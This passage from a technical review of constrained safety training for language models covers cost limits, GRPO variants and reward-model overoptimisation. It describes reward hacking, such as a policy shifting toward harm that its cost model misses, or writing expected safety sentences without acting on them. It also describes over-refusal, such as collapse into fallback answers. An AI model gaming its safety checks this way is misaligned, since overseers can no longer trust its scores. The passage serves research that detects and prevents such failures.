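### Another meaning of "constrained"

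Null-space constrained policy optimisation (December 2025) has a similar name but addresses a different problem. Safety training can damage a model's ability to do mathematics, write code or follow instructions. The method is meant to prevent this by removing the part of each safety update that would change the model's behaviour on these general tasks. If the safety gradient is (3, 4) and only the first parameter affects general tasks, the method updates the model with (0, 4).

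The constraint limits the direction in which the parameters may move. There is no limit on average cost and no multiplier, so a model can satisfy the constraint at every update and still be as harmful as its safety reward allows. In principle, one could use both, with a multiplier to weigh helpfulness against harm and the projection to protect other abilities.

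## Long responses and costs that arrive only at the end

Even with the right multiplier, the policy has to learn which of its tokens led to harm. The cost model helps little with this because it normally scores only the finished response. Harmful responses also become rare as training succeeds, so many batches contain none to learn from. Both problems get worse with reasoning models and agents, which may produce thousands of tokens before receiving a score.

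### One score on the last token

When the whole cost arrives at the last token, as in Safe RLHF, discounting weakens the signal at the start of a response. With a discount factor of 0.99, a typical value in robot control, a final cost of 1 shrinks to 0.99¹⁹⁹, or 0.135, at the first of 200 steps. For a 512-token response, the longest in Safe RLHF's training, it shrinks to 0.006 at the first token. The cost would then have almost no effect on how training changes the opening words. A policy could also lower its discounted cost by putting a long introduction before a harmful answer.

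The usual RLHF discount factor of 1 avoids this, but PPO then relies on the cost critic to identify which tokens caused the cost. The table shows an invented harmful answer with a final cost of 1.

| Part of the answer | Predicted cost before it | Predicted cost after it | Change in prediction | Final cost minus prediction before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Agreement to help | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
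| First instruction | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Last instruction | 0.8 | 1 (actual) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The change in prediction assigns most of the blame to the agreement to help, but only because this critic is good. With a critic that always predicted 0.1, it would assign all the blame, 0.9, to the last instruction. The final column is right on average even with a poor critic, but it assigns as much blame to the greeting as to the agreement.

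Generalised advantage estimation blends the two columns. Its setting runs from 0, which uses only the change in prediction, to 1, which uses only the final column. At 0.95, a common choice, an error in the critic's last prediction adds 0.6% of its size (0.95¹⁰⁰) to the advantage of a token a hundred tokens earlier, even without discounting. In a long response, the advantages of the early tokens therefore come almost entirely from the critic's predictions.

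The cost critic also has less to learn from than the reward critic. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, the KL penalty adds a small term to the reward at every token but not to the cost. *MTSA* (2025), which proposes a safety-training method for conversations, reports that critics often predict poorly when training covers several turns.

### Dividing the cost within a response

Engineers can rely less on the critic by scoring parts of a response directly. If five tokens in a 500-token program determine whether it is secure, and every token gets the same advantage, those five receive 1% of the signal. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) makes this argument and adds a reward for tokens that belong to a secure pattern. Vulnerabilities, according to the paper, are generally hard to trace to individual tokens, and its negative reward depends on a teacher model's verdict on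 the whole program. In other text, harm may likewise be harder to trace than safety, since sentences that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

*S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides a response's reward among its sentences, then divides each sentence's reward among its tokens. The shares within a sentence are never negative and add up to 100%. For example, if a three-token sentence has a reward of 0.6 and the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, the tokens receive 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12. A small network learns the shares during reinforcement learning, so nobody has to label tokens.

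The method divides rewards, but it could divide costs the same way. Because the parts add up to the original score, a limit on the total keeps its meaning when the discount factor is 1. If a judge instead assigned a cost of 1 to every harmful sentence, an answer with five such sentences would have a cost of 5, and engineers would have to choose a new limit.

Finer-grained costs can also be wrong. In control tasks, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) found that RLSF, which learns costs from judgements about segments of an episode, greatly overestimated those costs. The policy therefore behaved as if the limit were much stricter, which kept the true cost low but gave up reward unnecessarily.

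### When a batch contains no violation

Suppose 1% of responses break the safety rules, and each violation has a cost of 1. A batch of 128 responses then has a 28% chance of containing no violation. PPO with a critic still updates the policy on such a batch. If the critic predicts a cost of 0.01 for every response, they all did slightly better than predicted, so the cost term mildly reinforces all of them without providing any information about what to avoid.

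GRPO compares a group of responses to the same prompt, often eight, and calculates each advantage as

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

At a 1% violation rate, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no violation. All eight costs are then equal, so the cost adds nothing to the update. If one response breaks the rules, the mean cost is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the violation gets a standardised cost of 2.65. With four violations in the group, each would get 1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore partly compensates for the rarity of violations, provided that the group contains at least one.

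A group is informative about safety only if it contains both safe and unsafe responses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the probability of such a group as

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

where p is the chance of a safe response to the prompt and G is the group size. For groups of eight, the probability is 99% when p is 0.5, but only 8% when p is 0.99 or 0.01.

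The overall violation rate is therefore a poor guide to how much GRPO can learn. If 1% of prompts always produce harmful responses and the rest never do, the rate is 1% but no group contains both harmful and harmless responses. With a limit of 0.5%, the multiplier would keep rising while the policy received no cost signal. The limit would look impossible to meet from the training log, although a policy that refused those few prompts would meet it.

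Chen and colleagues encountered the unsafe version of this problem when they trained reasoning models using GRPO with a reward that depended only on whether a response was safe. Half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe. On difficult prompts, unsafe responses remained common and became more varied. They attribute the variety to the entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to explore. Without a safety signal, only this bonus and the KL penalty act on the policy. If the two have equal weight, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to the square root of its reference probability. Two unsafe responses with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would move to 0.75 and 0.25, making the output more varied but no safer.

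The proposed remedy, Beacon, adds supervised training on a safe example answer to each harmful prompt, which gives the update a direction even when every sampled answer is unsafe. It also concentrates on the responses in each group whose advantages differ most, and applies the KL penalty only to harmless prompts. On Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter reasoning model, Beacon reduced the average of three harmful-response rates and one excessive-refusal rate from 22.6% to 1.7%, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 24.9%. Beacon sets no limit on harm, but a constrained method could use the same supervised examples.

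Rare violations affect the multiplier differently, because its update depends on the whole batch and not on comparisons within a group. One violation in a batch of 128 gives a measured rate of 0.8%, which is below a limit of 1%. A policy exactly at the limit therefore lowers the multiplier in 63% of batches and raises it, by larger amounts on average, in the rest. Even a policy with twice the permitted rate lowers it in 27% of batches.

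If the multiplier becomes too large, helpful answers can become rare. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, studied a related problem without a cost limit. They gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate amount for a safe fallback, such as admitting defeat. In a maze task with a fallback reward of 0.4, policies trained with GRPO always chose the fallback after a few updates. The policy gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left on the other outcomes, so such a policy can hardly recover.

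Arora and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − a)·log P(success) + a·log(1 − P(error))

where a sets the degree of caution. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, their most cautious model made errors on 8.9% of attempts, compared with 79.1% for ordinary training, and lost only 3.1 percentage points of success. The logarithms help most when good outcomes are rare. At an error rate of 99%, the second logarithm multiplies the usual gradient by 100, but at an error rate of 1% it multiplies it by only 1.01. This objective could help a model that has collapsed into refusing, but it would do little to correct rare violations.

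### Combining GRPO with a multiplier

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, add limits to GRPO and show that the obvious way of doing so distorts the weights. Each cost in their method is 1 if an episode breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the limit is a violation rate. The obvious approach combines the reward R and the costs C₁ and C₂ into one score,

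S = R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂

and then standardises S within the group. Let σ be the standard deviation of each quantity in the group, and Z its standardised value. The advantage becomes

A = (σ_R/σ_S)·Z_R − (λ₁σ₁/σ_S)·Z₁ − (λ₂σ₂/σ_S)·Z₂

The standard deviation of the combined score, σ_S, appears in every term and depends on both multipliers. Raising λ₁ usually makes σ_S larger, which reduces the effective weights of the reward and the other cost. Constrained GRPO instead standardises each quantity before adding them:

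A = Z_R − λ₁Z₁ − λ₂Z₂

Here is an invented group of four responses to one prompt.

| Response | Reward | Privacy violation | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The reward has a standard deviation of 1, and each cost has a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the multiplier on insults stays at 2 while the multiplier on privacy violations rises from 2 to 6.

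| Calculation | Privacy multiplier | Effective weight of reward | Of privacy | Of insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then standardise | 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Add, then standardise | 6 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Standardise, then add | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Standardise, then add | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

When the costs are added before they are normalised, tripling the privacy multiplier raises the effective weight of privacy by only 57% and almost halves the effective weights of the other two costs. The distortion is greatest when only one cost varies within a group. That cost then has an effective weight of 1, whether its multiplier is 0.01 or 10.

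The shared denominator also changes the weight of the reward relative to the other constraints, as Girgis and colleagues write, but only when training averages over groups. Within a single group, it divides every term by the same number, so the relative weights stay the same. In the table, for example, reward and insults have equal weights both before and after the change. But if privacy violations vary in some groups and insults in others, a higher privacy multiplier shrinks the reward term only in the groups where privacy violations vary.

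Girgis and colleagues' calculation introduces another distortion because it standardises the reward separately. A group whose rewards differ by 0.01 gets as strong a reward signal as one whose rewards differ by 3. They acknowledge that the method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective. The multiplier can still bring violations down to the limit, but the policy may lose more reward than necessary.

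In practice they also rescale the weights to add up to 1, which keeps the updates from growing. In the example, the weights of 1, 2 and 2 become 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, then 0.11, 0.67 and 0.22 after the change. Raising one multiplier therefore still reduces the other weights, but by an amount that does not depend on the group. However, a constraint the policy cannot meet gradually takes nearly all the weight, which Girgis and colleagues warn can stall progress on the others.

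### Results in a grid, on the road and in arithmetic

The simplest test was a 10-by-10 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal within 80 steps. A fifth of the squares were lava, and the agent's battery lost 5% of its charge at every step unless it stopped to recharge. The limits were 1% each for stepping on lava and for letting the battery run low. Training used groups of eight and 512,000 episodes, and was repeated with five random seeds.

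When the reward and costs were added before being standardised, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. The agent reached the goal less reliably as a result. Standardising each quantity before adding them let the violation rates rise towards their limits and made training more stable. In a separate test with fixed weights, adding first made the agent avoid lava almost completely at a weight of only 0.01. A likely reason is that many groups contained no successful episode. The reward did not vary within those groups, so the lava cost had its full effect even at a tiny weight.

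The driving test used a three-billion-parameter vision-language model that planned four seconds of driving at a time. Three constraints required it to avoid causing collisions, stay within the drivable area and follow the direction of traffic, each in at least 99% of scenes. The reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. The table gives results on 450 real scenes, except for the last column, which covers 5,462 synthetic scenes in which the car often started in a poor position.

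| Method | No collision caused | Stayed on drivable area | Progress | Overall score | Overall score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| GRPO, add then standardise | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| GRPO, standardise then add | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |

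Standardising before adding improved the overall score in both settings, but no method met the 99% requirement for collisions or for the drivable area. Adding first put too little weight on the constraints here, the opposite of what happened in the grid. The multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet the policy kept favouring progress. PPO with a multiplier caused the fewest collisions and scored best on synthetic scenes, even with a discount factor of 0.99, but it needed a critic with three billion parameters.

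For the mathematics test, Girgis and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The reward favoured short answers, while the constraints set minimum rates for correct answers, correct formatting and whole-number results. The table shows the share of correct answers on the test set.

| Model size | Required | PPO with a multiplier | GRPO, add then standardise | GRPO, standardise then add |
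|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

Standardising first was clearly better than adding first at every size. Every policy met its requirements on the training problems, but none gave enough correct answers on the test problems, which were new problems of the same kind.

None of these experiments tested harmlessness. They used fixed rules to detect violations, so they did not involve a cost model's errors or disagreement over what counts as harm. *SafeDojo* has since applied the same separate standardisation to robot models, but it tests physical safety, not harmful text.

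### A test on harmful requests

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, applied the method to requests that combine text and images. The policy was Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with two billion parameters. Two constraints capped harmful help at 10% of harmful prompts and refusals at 10% of harmless ones. A separate language model estimated the probability that each response was harmful or a refusal.

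On harmful prompts, Han's reward was 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability of harm. With the penalty included, it became 1 − (1 + λ)p, where λ is the multiplier. Standardising this score removes the factor 1 + λ, so the multiplier has no effect on the update. In three runs, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet 10.2% of responses to new harmful prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9% for ordinary GRPO without limits.

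Han tried two ways of preserving the multiplier. The first standardises reward and cost separately, as in Constrained GRPO. The second subtracts the group mean without dividing by anything, which keeps the original Lagrangian weights. The table gives the average share of harmful responses over three runs.

| Advantage calculation | No limits | Limits with raw scores | Limits with corrected scores |
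|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised within the group | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Group mean subtracted only | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |

Correcting the scores mattered more than the limits alone. The scoring model overestimated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so a measured rate of 10% would have required an impossible true rate of −6%. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising and discouraged refusals that were already rare. After Han corrected the scores with a curve fitted to labelled responses, this multiplier stayed near zero.

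In this test, the improvement in safety came with more refusals of harmless queries. On 100 harmless queries chosen because they look risky, the refusal rate rose from 1.3% under ordinary GRPO to 4.0% with separate standardisation and corrected scores. Han reports a refusal rate of at most 2% on a set of 400 harmless queries.

To avoid GRPO groups with no safety signal, Han sampled four responses to each of 598 harmful prompts and kept the 130 that produced both harmful and harmless ones. Training used 120 of these. This selection left out prompts that had produced only harmful responses, and it meant that the 10% limit applied to an unusual set of prompts. The improvement still extended beyond the training data. On HADES, a collection of attacks hidden in images, harmful responses fell from 28.9% to 12.8%.

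### Reasoning traces, conversations and agents

Constrained methods have mostly been tried on short responses. Average answer lengths in Girgis and colleagues' mathematics test ranged from 120 to 753 tokens, and Han limited responses to 384 tokens. A reasoning model can write many times as much before it answers, which makes e-COP's loop of one gradient step per token even less practical.

Length also affects how strongly GRPO penalises harm. The version that Chen and colleagues describe divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. With the same advantage, each token in a harmful 10,000-token response therefore gets a twentieth of the weight of a token in a 500-token response. The formula in Girgis and colleagues' paper sums over tokens without this division, so long responses have more influence on the update, including on the many tokens unrelated to the harm.

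*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a language model to find the first sentence in a reasoning trace that identifies the request as harmful. The earlier this sentence appears, the higher the reward, and a trace without one gets zero. The method multiplies this reward by a safety score for the whole trace, so a trace that identifies the harm early but continues with harmful reasoning gets a low reward. This gives the policy a more specific target than a single final score, but a model could learn to write the expected sentence without using it in its decision.

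In a conversation, harm can build up over several turns. *MTSA* argues that training only on the last turn makes the training conversations unlike those in deployment, so safety generalises less well. Its method instead fits the policy to an estimate of future reward at each turn, without relying on a critic.

*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) starts from a constraint over whole conversations but converts it into a weighted objective for training. A large vision-language model scores each turn, and turns whose safety scores vary more between sampled conversations get more weight. A weight based on variance alone would ignore turns where the model being trained always fails, because the variance of a 0-or-1 score is 0.25 when half of the samples are unsafe but zero when all of them are.

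Agents have a similar problem with individual actions. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains agents to use tools safely with GRPO, but scores the whole task instead of each step. If an agent deletes the wrong file at step 12 of 100, the other 99 steps get the same low score. The method excludes text returned by the tools from the update, so the agent is trained only on its own words.

The more actions a task involves, the lower the chance of harm per action must also be to meet the same limit for the whole task. If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm and the chances are independent, a task with 100 actions has a 9.5% chance of at least one harmful action, and a task with 1,000 has a 63% chance. To keep that chance at 1% for a 100-action task, the chance per action would have to be about 0.01%.

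### Conversations without a fixed end

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) treats interaction with a model as a process that may continue forever, and discounts later steps so that the totals stay finite. The policy maximises discounted helpfulness while keeping discounted harmlessness at or above a required amount b. The method needs no reward or cost model, because people judge sampled interactions during training.

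In their main algorithm, the policy produces two interactions from the same state, and one of the interactions begins with a specified action. Several people choose which interaction is more helpful and which is more harmless. If 73% prefer the interaction that begins with the specified action, inverting the Bradley–Terry formula gives that action an advantage of about 1. People also judge whether individual interactions are acceptable, which provides an estimate of how far the policy is above or below b. The algorithm uses the advantages to update the policy and this estimate to update the multiplier.

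Liu and colleagues prove that the average loss of reward and the average violation over T updates are at most a constant times

1/√T + L·√(log M / M) + γᴴ/(1 − γ)

The first part shrinks with more updates. M is the number of people who judge each comparison, and L measures how much the inversion magnifies errors in the estimated preferences. The last part comes from stopping each interaction after H steps. It is 0.002 with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 80 steps. With γ at 0.99, reaching the same value would take about 1,070 steps. The result concerns an average over updates, so the final policy could still exceed the limit.

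The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, and a policy that can take any distribution over actions in each state. At least one policy must also satisfy the constraint by some margin. Finally, the proof requires exact knowledge of the formula that links preferences to underlying scores, which is a strong assumption when real annotators disagree for many reasons.

The number of human judgements is the main practical obstacle. The experiment used 10 states and 4 actions, with computer-generated judgements in place of people. With 64 judges, 40 state–action pairs and two questions about each pair, a single update needs at least 5,120 comparisons. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would need about four million for one state. A second algorithm needs far fewer judgements because it changes the whole policy slightly in a random direction and compares interactions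 from the two versions. However, halving the first part of its error takes 16 times as many updates, while the main algorithm needs only four times as many. Neither algorithm has been tried on a language model.

Discounting is also questionable for safety. If each step is a turn and γ is 0.9, harm in turn 20 counts for 13.5% as much as the same harm in turn 1. An attacker who works up to a dangerous request would cause harm in the late turns, which the constraint weights least. Treating the conversation as a finite episode without discounting weights every turn equally, but engineers then have to decide where the episode ends.

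## When the reward model or the cost model is wrong

A limit on a learned cost restricts the scores that responses receive, so it limits harm only to the extent that those scores are right. Training makes scoring errors matter more because the policy keeps moving towards whatever scores well.

### How quality falls while a score rises

Asking people to judge every stage of many training runs would be too expensive, so researchers usually study this problem with a stand-in for human judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to choose the better response in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those choices. Finally, they trained a policy to maximise a proxy's score, without a KL penalty, and scored its responses with the gold model.

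The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score in reinforcement learning closely followed

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

where the constants a and b depend on the proxy. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). With invented values of 1 for a and 0.4 for b, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20, and is back at its starting level when the divergence reaches 148. A better proxy that lowered b to 0.3 would move the peak to 3.1, at a divergence of 106.

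Gao and colleagues found a similar curve, d·(a − b·d), for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the gold score, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with six billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the KL penalty may be sensitive to the training settings.

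The fall requires something other than ordinary random error, such as a type of response that the proxy consistently overrates. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, the gold score would rise half as fast as the proxy score, on average, and would never turn down.

Later work suggests that these errors are more common on responses unlike the reward model's training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained Alpaca-7B against proxy reward models with up to 2.7 billion parameters and used an eight-billion-parameter gold reward model for comparison. They classed a response as unfamiliar if it contained a token that would be very unlikely in the proxy's training data. In one run, the proxy agreed with the gold model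 on 75.9% of comparisons involving familiar responses, but on only 58.1% of those involving unfamiliar ones. Two repeat runs showed smaller gaps, of 9 and 16 percentage points. As training went on, the policy produced more unfamiliar responses, which the proxy scored less reliably.

The decline also appeared when GPT-4o replaced the gold model as judge. Halfway through a PPO run, the policy beat its starting model in 50.8% of comparisons. By the end it won 46.8%, although its proxy score had risen throughout. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes such a decline as inevitable when strongly optimising an imperfect score moves a policy far enough from where it started.

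### How a policy can meet the limit and stay harmful

For Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues fitted a "unified" cost model to data from all three rounds and used it to evaluate their policies. On test data, it correctly ranked 70.44% of pairs and correctly classified 85.83% of responses as safe or unsafe. Noisy labels account for part of the ranking error, since the annotators often disagreed about safety. The test responses came from the same collection as the training data, so these figures do not measure how well the cost model performs on responses that a policy has learned to produce because they score well.

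Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many errors are false alarms and how many are missed harms. Suppose a cost model misclassifies 14% of harmful responses and 14% of harmless ones, and 2.45% of a policy's responses are harmful. The cost model then flags about 16% of all responses, and nearly nine in ten of those are harmless. Even a perfectly safe policy could meet a 5% limit on flagged responses only by avoiding the harmless topics that trigger false alarms.

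Harm that the cost model misses is more dangerous than false alarms. In a hypothetical case where 10% of responses are harmful and the cost model wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, training changes the type of harm the policy produces without reducing the amount.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 10% | 10% |
| Share of harmful responses that the cost model misses | 20% | 90% |
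| Harmful and flagged | 8% | 1% |
| Safe but flagged | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All flagged responses | 8.9% | 1.9% |
| Most harm possible under a 5% limit on flagged responses | 5.1% | 44% |

The flagged share falls by almost four fifths, but harm does not fall at all. The flagged share is now well below the 5% limit, so the multiplier falls, which reduces the remaining pressure against harm. At the new miss rate, 44% of responses could be harmful without the flagged share exceeding the limit.

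Even a small penalty on cost can shift the policy towards harmful responses that the cost model misses. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to exp((r − λc)/β), where r is the reward, c is the cost and λ is the multiplier on the cost. Suppose β is 0.1, a flagged response has a cost of 1, and an equally rewarding response that the cost model misses has a cost of 0. A λ of only 0.36 then makes missed responses about 36 times as likely relative to flagged ones, which is enough to raise the share of harmful responses that the cost model misses from 20% to 90%.

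The change barely increases the KL penalty. If the proportions in the table hold for every prompt and nothing else about the policy changes, it adds about 0.11 to the KL divergence, compared with up to 0.19 for picking the better of two sampled responses. A penalty that stops a policy from producing nonsense can therefore still allow it to replace one type of harm with another.

Peng and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Safe RLHF training improved Alpaca-7B much more according to the cost model than according to GPT-4o, which still judged almost half of the responses unsafe. The gap could have arisen because the policy exploited the cost model, but it could also reflect GPT-4o's stricter standard, which was already evident before training. However, human annotators found few harmful responses from the final Safe RLHF model, so training against a learned cost can greatly reduce real harm,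 at least on prompts like those used in training.

### How the multiplier responds to each kind of error

Errors in the reward model and the cost model can affect the multiplier very differently. In the earlier two-answer example, the full answer has reward 4 and cost 3, the guarded answer has reward 2 and cost 1, and the limit on average cost is 1.5. The table shows the result of training if one of the models misjudges an answer.

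| Error | Multiplier | Policy's choice | True reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Settles around 1 | Full answer 25% of the time | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Reward model gives the full answer 6 | Settles around 2 | Full answer 25% of the time | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Reward model gives a useless answer of cost 1 a reward of 5 | Falls to 0 | Useless answer always | 0 | 1 |
| Cost model gives the full answer 1 | Falls to 0 | Full answer always | 4 | 3 |
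| Cost model gives the guarded answer 2 | Rises without end | Guarded answer always | 2 | 1 |

If the reward model overrates a harmful answer, the multiplier can rise to compensate, because the cost model still detects the harm. But the multiplier doesn't help when the reward model overrates an answer that is useless and harmless. The policy then gives that useless answer every time while staying within the cost limit.

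If the cost model assigns too low a cost to harmful answers, the multiplier falls when it should rise, and the true cost reaches twice the limit. If it assigns too high a cost to safe answers, the limit becomes impossible to meet, as happened with the limit on refusals in Han's experiment.

A low multiplier and an average cost below the limit can therefore mean that training has worked or that the cost model has failed. Engineers can tell which by having people check a random sample of responses that the cost model did not flag. In the example of shifting harm, a sample of 500 would contain about 11 harmful responses before the shift and 46 after.

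Constraints have one advantage over a fixed weight when the cost model is imperfect. Once the average cost meets the limit, the multiplier falls and training stops pushing the cost score down. Training with a fixed weight keeps rewarding lower scores, even if they no longer mean less harm.

### Holding each reward where it stops being useful

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, applied the same idea to rewards. Engineers often build a reward from several components, each measuring a different aspect of quality. Each component may stop tracking real quality at a different score, so no single stopping time suits them all. Moskovitz and colleagues call this score the component's proxy point. Their method finds each proxy point and uses constraints to hold the component there.

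Moskovitz and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, an early language model, by having it write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the real reply, allowing for synonyms. The other was 1 if a classifier found the same intent in both replies, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. They used the average of six other automatic metrics as the true evaluation, three measuring overlap with the real reply and three measuring variety and length. They chose these metrics to produce overoptimisation, not to represent human preferences.

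To find the proxy points, they trained PPO on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and recorded both rewards and the evaluation. As expected, the evaluation rose and then fell. But the two rewards are correlated, so the best level of one depends on the other. They therefore fitted a surface to the evaluation as a function of both rewards and took its highest point, ignoring regions with little data. They used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

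They then compared several ways of using these thresholds with ordinary PPO.

| Method | What it maximises | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Fixed weighted sum of the rewards | KL divergence within a target |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of the rewards to their proxy points, with fixed weights | None |
| All-PPO | Fixed weighted sum of the rewards | Each reward at or below its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Similarity to the starting policy | Each reward at or above its proxy point |
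| ξ-PPO | Similarity to the starting policy | Each reward exactly at its proxy point |

The last two methods reverse the usual roles of reward and KL penalty. They minimise KL divergence from the initial policy, subject to constraints on reward. The policy would stay where it started without these constraints, so it moves only as far as needed to earn the required rewards.

In ξ-PPO, the combined advantage is

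(2 − m₁ − m₂)·A_KL + m₁A₁ + m₂A₂

where A_KL is the advantage for similarity to the starting policy, A₁ and A₂ are the advantages for the two rewards, and each weight m is a multiplier squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose METEOR is below its proxy point and has a weight of 0.8, while intent is above its own and has a weight of −0.3. The update then raises METEOR, lowers intent and gives similarity a weight of 1.5. In μ-PPO the weights run from 0 to 1, so it can stop raising a reward but cannot directly lower it.

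Moskovitz and colleagues made two changes that helped. They reduced the momentum in the multiplier's optimiser, because otherwise the weights stayed high long after the policy had satisfied a condition. They also checked the conditions against the rewards the policy received rather than the critics' predictions, which were poor early in training.

Over five runs, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved better evaluation scores than the other methods, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The comparison was reasonably fair to PPO, which used the best fixed weights from ten preliminary runs, the same number needed to find the proxy points. All-PPO did worse, probably because its multipliers and rewards oscillated. With μ-PPO, intent rose past its proxy point, which may explain why μ-PPO finished behind ξ-PPO.

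When training lasted three times as long, ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO, whose fixed weights suited the original duration. Setting the thresholds 10% higher or lower reduced the final score. The jointly fitted proxy points worked better than those found for each reward separately.

These results support capping a learned score to prevent overoptimisation, but they come from a small model evaluated with automatic metrics and no measure of harm. Safety training could use a similar cap on the helpfulness reward, together with the limit on cost. RePO already does something comparable for cost by replacing negative costs with zero, which removes any benefit from pushing the cost score far below the boundary.

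### The same method with a learned reward model

Dai, Chen and colleagues tested ξ-PPO with a single reward model based on a language model. They trained PPO several times without a KL penalty, noted the proxy score at which the gold score began to fall in each run, and chose the most cautious of these scores as the threshold. They also clipped the multiplier instead of squeezing it smoothly, because the smooth version reacted too slowly in their short runs.

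The constraint held the proxy score near the threshold, but the gold score kept changing. Training was unstable, and average response length varied unpredictably. Dai, Chen and colleagues conclude that a proxy score alone may not show when overoptimisation begins.

Many policies can have the same average score. One might give concise, accurate answers, while another pads weak answers with details that the reward model scores highly. In principle, ξ-PPO should converge to the policy closest to the starting model, but an oscillating multiplier may prevent this. The experiment comes from a paper that proposes a rival method, and it does not separate the effect of this instability from that of a poorly chosen threshold. Still, it is a more realistic test than the original, and its result is less encouraging.

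### The need for a trusted evaluation

Finding a proxy point requires the evaluation that a learned reward was meant to replace. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods need some access to it. This evaluation is almost free with automatic metrics but could be expensive with human judges. Checking 20 candidate policies with 1,000 labelled responses each would take 20,000 judgements, and an estimated harm rate of 5% would still have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

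They tried to reduce the amount of training by searching for the thresholds within a single run. Their version uses Nelder–Mead, a search method that needs no gradients. With two rewards, it keeps three pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle. ξ-PPO trains the policy towards each pair in turn, and the evaluation scores the result. The search then replaces the worst pair, usually by reflecting it across the midpoint of the other two.

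This single run took 256,000 steps, whereas ten runs to find the thresholds and one to use them would take about 1.4 million. The search performed well, but Moskovitz and colleagues caution that few pairs of thresholds were achievable, so the first triangle may already have contained a good one. The search also needs an evaluation for each new pair, so it saves computation but still requires human judgement.

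Engineers with enough human judgements to find proxy points could instead use those judgements to stop training at the right time or to correct the reward model. With proxy points, engineers can handle several rewards separately, whereas early stopping halts optimisation of all of them at once. But the points may become outdated whenever engineers refit a reward model, and the case for finding them is weak when there is only one reward.

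### Distrusting unfamiliar responses

Several proposals try to make the scores more conservative. One approach is to score each response with an ensemble of reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) introduced two of the ensemble methods that Dai, Chen and colleagues tested. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, while uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. If four models score a response 2, 2, 2 and 6, the worst-case score is 2. The average and the variance are both 3, so with a variance weight of 0.5 the uncertainty-weighted score is 1.5.

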